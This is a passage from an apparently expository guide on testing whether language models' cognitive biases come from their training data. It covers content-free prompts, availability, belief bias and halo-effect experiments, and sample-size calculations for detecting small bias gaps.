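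6. Vary the wording, the order of the options and the random seed. Bose describes a study of eleven biases in eight models, in which the choice of wording caused more uncertainty than chance did for most biases. The format of the answer matters too. When Jhang had models attach weights to several estimates, three measures of error rose by 2 to 4 points. The format should therefore be identical in the versions under comparison.

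7. Compare the base model with its tuned versions. A bias that appears only after instruction tuning needs some explanation besides the pretraining corpus. This comparison is informative only if the base model does the task better than chance. Swapping the instruction data between two base models, as Itzhak and colleagues did, helps to show which stage matters more.

8. Supply the missing fact in the prompt. If the error goes away, the model can use the fact but didn't know it or didn't recall it. If the error remains, ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

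9. Change the training data, if possible. The earlier steps can make a data origin more or less plausible, but this is the only one that tests it directly. The best design trains two copies of a model on equal amounts of text with opposite skews, so that any general effect of extra training is the same for both.

### A preference for common words

A model may favour an answer just because the word is common in its training text. Researchers call this common-token bias, and it is easy to mistake for a false belief. If a model answers "France" when asked whether France or Brazil is larger, the error may come from a false belief about the countries' sizes or only from how common the word "France" is in the training text.

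A content-free prompt can help to separate the effect of a question from the model's default preference. Suppose the model gives France 60% and Brazil 40% in answer to a question, but 75% and 25% when "N/A" replaces the question. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 0.8 for France and 1.6 for Brazil, or 33% and 67% after rescaling. The question therefore moved the model towards Brazil, but not far enough to overcome its default preference for France.

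This correction, like Lin and Ng's test of the drug classifier, doesn't account for the possibility that the default is a sensible base rate. A simpler check is to ask which country is smaller, as Chan and colleagues did. A model that is only biased towards the word "France" will give the same answer again. This check also works when the model's probabilities aren't available.

Common-token bias comes from text frequency, but it needs a different remedy. Adding accurate documents about the size of Brazil might do little if the model has already learned the fact and the problem is how it selects words.

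### Availability: which cause kills more people?

Suppose researchers suspect that a model overestimates deaths from causes that are often in the news. The norm is the number of deaths from each cause in one country in one year. They count the documents in the corpus that report a death from each cause, then write questions about pairs of causes. In half the pairs, the deadlier cause has more reports, and in the other half it has fewer. Both halves need the same mix of easy and hard comparisons, since it is easier to rank heart disease against lightning than against cancer. The measure is:

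availability gap = accuracy when the reports favour the right answer − accuracy when they favour the wrong one

The researchers ask which cause kills more people in half the questions and which kills fewer in the other half, so that a preference for common words cancels out. Pairs with almost equal numbers of reports are the control, because a trivial difference in coverage should not predict the model's errors. The researchers then repeat the test with the true death counts in the prompt. If the gap disappears, the problem is in the model's recall, but if it remains, the model favours the heavily reported cause even when given the counts.

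If the gap is no larger for pairs with very unequal coverage than for pairs with slightly unequal coverage, that counts against a data origin. If the base model does the task well and has no gap, that counts against pretraining as the source. A gap that follows the counts closely still isn't proof, because heavily reported causes may have something else in common that the matching didn't control for.

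A training experiment could settle, for a small case, whether a bias comes from the data. Researchers invent two diseases and write an official report saying that one killed 6,000 people and the other 4,000. They train two copies of a model on this report and on 1,000 news stories about individual deaths. For the first copy, 900 of the stories are about the deadlier disease, and for the second, 900 are about the other one. The researchers swap the diseases' names in half the training runs so that neither name has an advantage.

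If the first copy names the wrong disease 10% of the time and the second does so 40% of the time, the news stories caused the difference. If both are wrong 10% of the time, the result is evidence against the bias coming from the data, at least for this amount of text. The researchers should also ask each copy for the totals in the official report. A copy that gives both totals correctly but still names the wrong disease is a much clearer case of availability bias than one that never learned them.

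### Belief bias: valid arguments with false conclusions

For belief bias, the norm is logical validity and the measure is the content effect score. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that valid arguments with false conclusions are rare in the training data, but their frequency is harder to measure because a phrase search can't find them. Researchers would have to sample arguments at random from the corpus and have people judge whether each one is valid and whether its conclusion is true.

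The test arguments should be new and about real things, and each logical form should appear with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Versions with nonsense words are the control. Replacing one nonsense word with another should not change the model's verdict, and the share of nonsense arguments it accepts shows any general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid".

The prompt already contains the premises, so there is no missing fact to supply. The nearest equivalent is to let the model write out its reasoning, which shows whether it can do the logic but not where the bias came from.

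In the training experiment, two copies of a base model train on the same number of additional arguments, half of them valid. In the first copy's text, nearly all valid arguments have true conclusions and nearly all invalid ones have false conclusions. In the second copy's text, validity and truth are unrelated. If the first copy then has a much higher content effect score, this kind of skew can cause belief bias. If both copies learn to judge nonsense arguments well but have the same content effect score on real ones, the result counts against Bertolazzi and colleagues' explanation.

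To show that skewed data causes belief bias, the researchers need to see the bias grow in the copy trained on the skewed text. A low score for the second copy would not be enough by itself, because practice on varied arguments might correct the bias whatever had caused it.

Even if this experiment found no effect, models could still have learned the bias from people's written verdicts on arguments. Another experiment could test that by training the two copies on identical arguments, one with correct verdicts and the other with verdicts biased towards believable conclusions.

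### Halo effect: one essay, two universities

For the halo effect, an unbiased judgment depends only on the quality of the essay. The researchers take new essays, swap the names of the writers' universities, and tell the model that they assigned the names at random, so that a rational reader has no reason to use them.

To separate the effect of volume from that of praise, the researchers should look for universities that are mentioned about equally often but have different shares of praise, and others that have similar shares of praise but are mentioned more or less often. Pairs of plain invented names are the control, and any difference in the model's answers about them is a rough measure of the noise.

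An invented name that sounds prestigious is also worth testing. If "the Royal Institute of Advanced Science" gets as large an advantage as Harvard, the advantage can't be explained by training data about Harvard specifically. The bias could still come from the data, because the model could have learned there that words such as "royal" suggest quality.

In the training experiment, the researchers invent two universities, Northmere and Calder. They train one copy of the model on 1,000 articles that praise Northmere's buildings and sports teams and 1,000 that criticise Calder's. They train a second copy on the same articles with the names swapped. None of the articles mentions teaching or research, so they give no good reason to expect better essays from either university.

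If the first copy scores Northmere's essays 0.3 points higher and the second scores Calder's 0.3 points higher, the praise caused a halo effect. If both copies score Northmere's essays 0.3 points higher, the slant in these articles did not cause the preference, which may come from the name itself. Two more copies, trained on neutral articles that mention one university ten times as often as the other, would test whether the number of mentions has an effect without praise.

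### How many questions a 5-point gap requires

Small biases require large tests. To compare accuracy on two separate groups of questions, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions in each group. The number depends on how accurate the model is:

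| Accuracy in the two groups | Questions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 95% and 90% | 430 |

The availability test above uses this design. A belief bias test needs about 500 arguments of each of the four kinds to detect a content effect score of 0.05 if accuracy is around 80%. SemEval's English test had about 48 of each.

The halo test can be smaller because the same essay appears under both names. If the model's verdict is pass or fail, the test depends only on the essays whose verdict changes with the name. Suppose the famous name turns 10% of verdicts from fail to pass and 5% from pass to fail, for a net gap of 5 points. The test then needs about 470 essays (7.84 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025). If the name changed twice as many verdicts for the same net gap, the test would need twice as many essays.

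Repeating a question in different wordings adds less information than asking a new question, because answers to the same question tend to agree. If each question has five wordings and the answers correlate at 0.6, five answers are worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The availability test would then need about 740 questions in each group instead of 1,090, but it would need 3,700 answers per group. Writing more questions is usually a better use of effort.

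Bose's experiment has 41,904 trials, but they are spread over so many conditions that each result rests on only 120 to 160 answers. With 160 answers in each of two groups and accuracy near 50%, a test would reliably detect only gaps of about 15 percentage points or more. The jump from 0% to 83.3% was far larger than that, but a bias of 5 points would probably have gone unnoticed. Even a result of zero in 120 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

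Testing many biases at once requires even more questions. Out of 45 tests where no bias exists, two or three will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Dividing the 5% by 45 is a simple correction, but it roughly doubles the number of questions each test needs.

Researchers should also decide in advance how large a bias has to be to matter. Jhang did this before testing recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one of these effects exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set.

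To show that data caused a bias, researchers have to compare the gaps in two models, and each gap has its own random error. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two gaps therefore takes about twice as many questions in each group as detecting a 5-point gap in one model, or 2,180 at the accuracies used above. Asking both models the same questions should reduce this number somewhat.

Asking more questions doesn't remove the differences between training runs. Suppose that retraining a model on the same data with a new random seed typically moves its gap by 4 points. To detect a 5-point effect of the data, researchers would need about ten runs on each dataset. With three runs each, the number Itzhak and colleagues used for each combination, they could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more.
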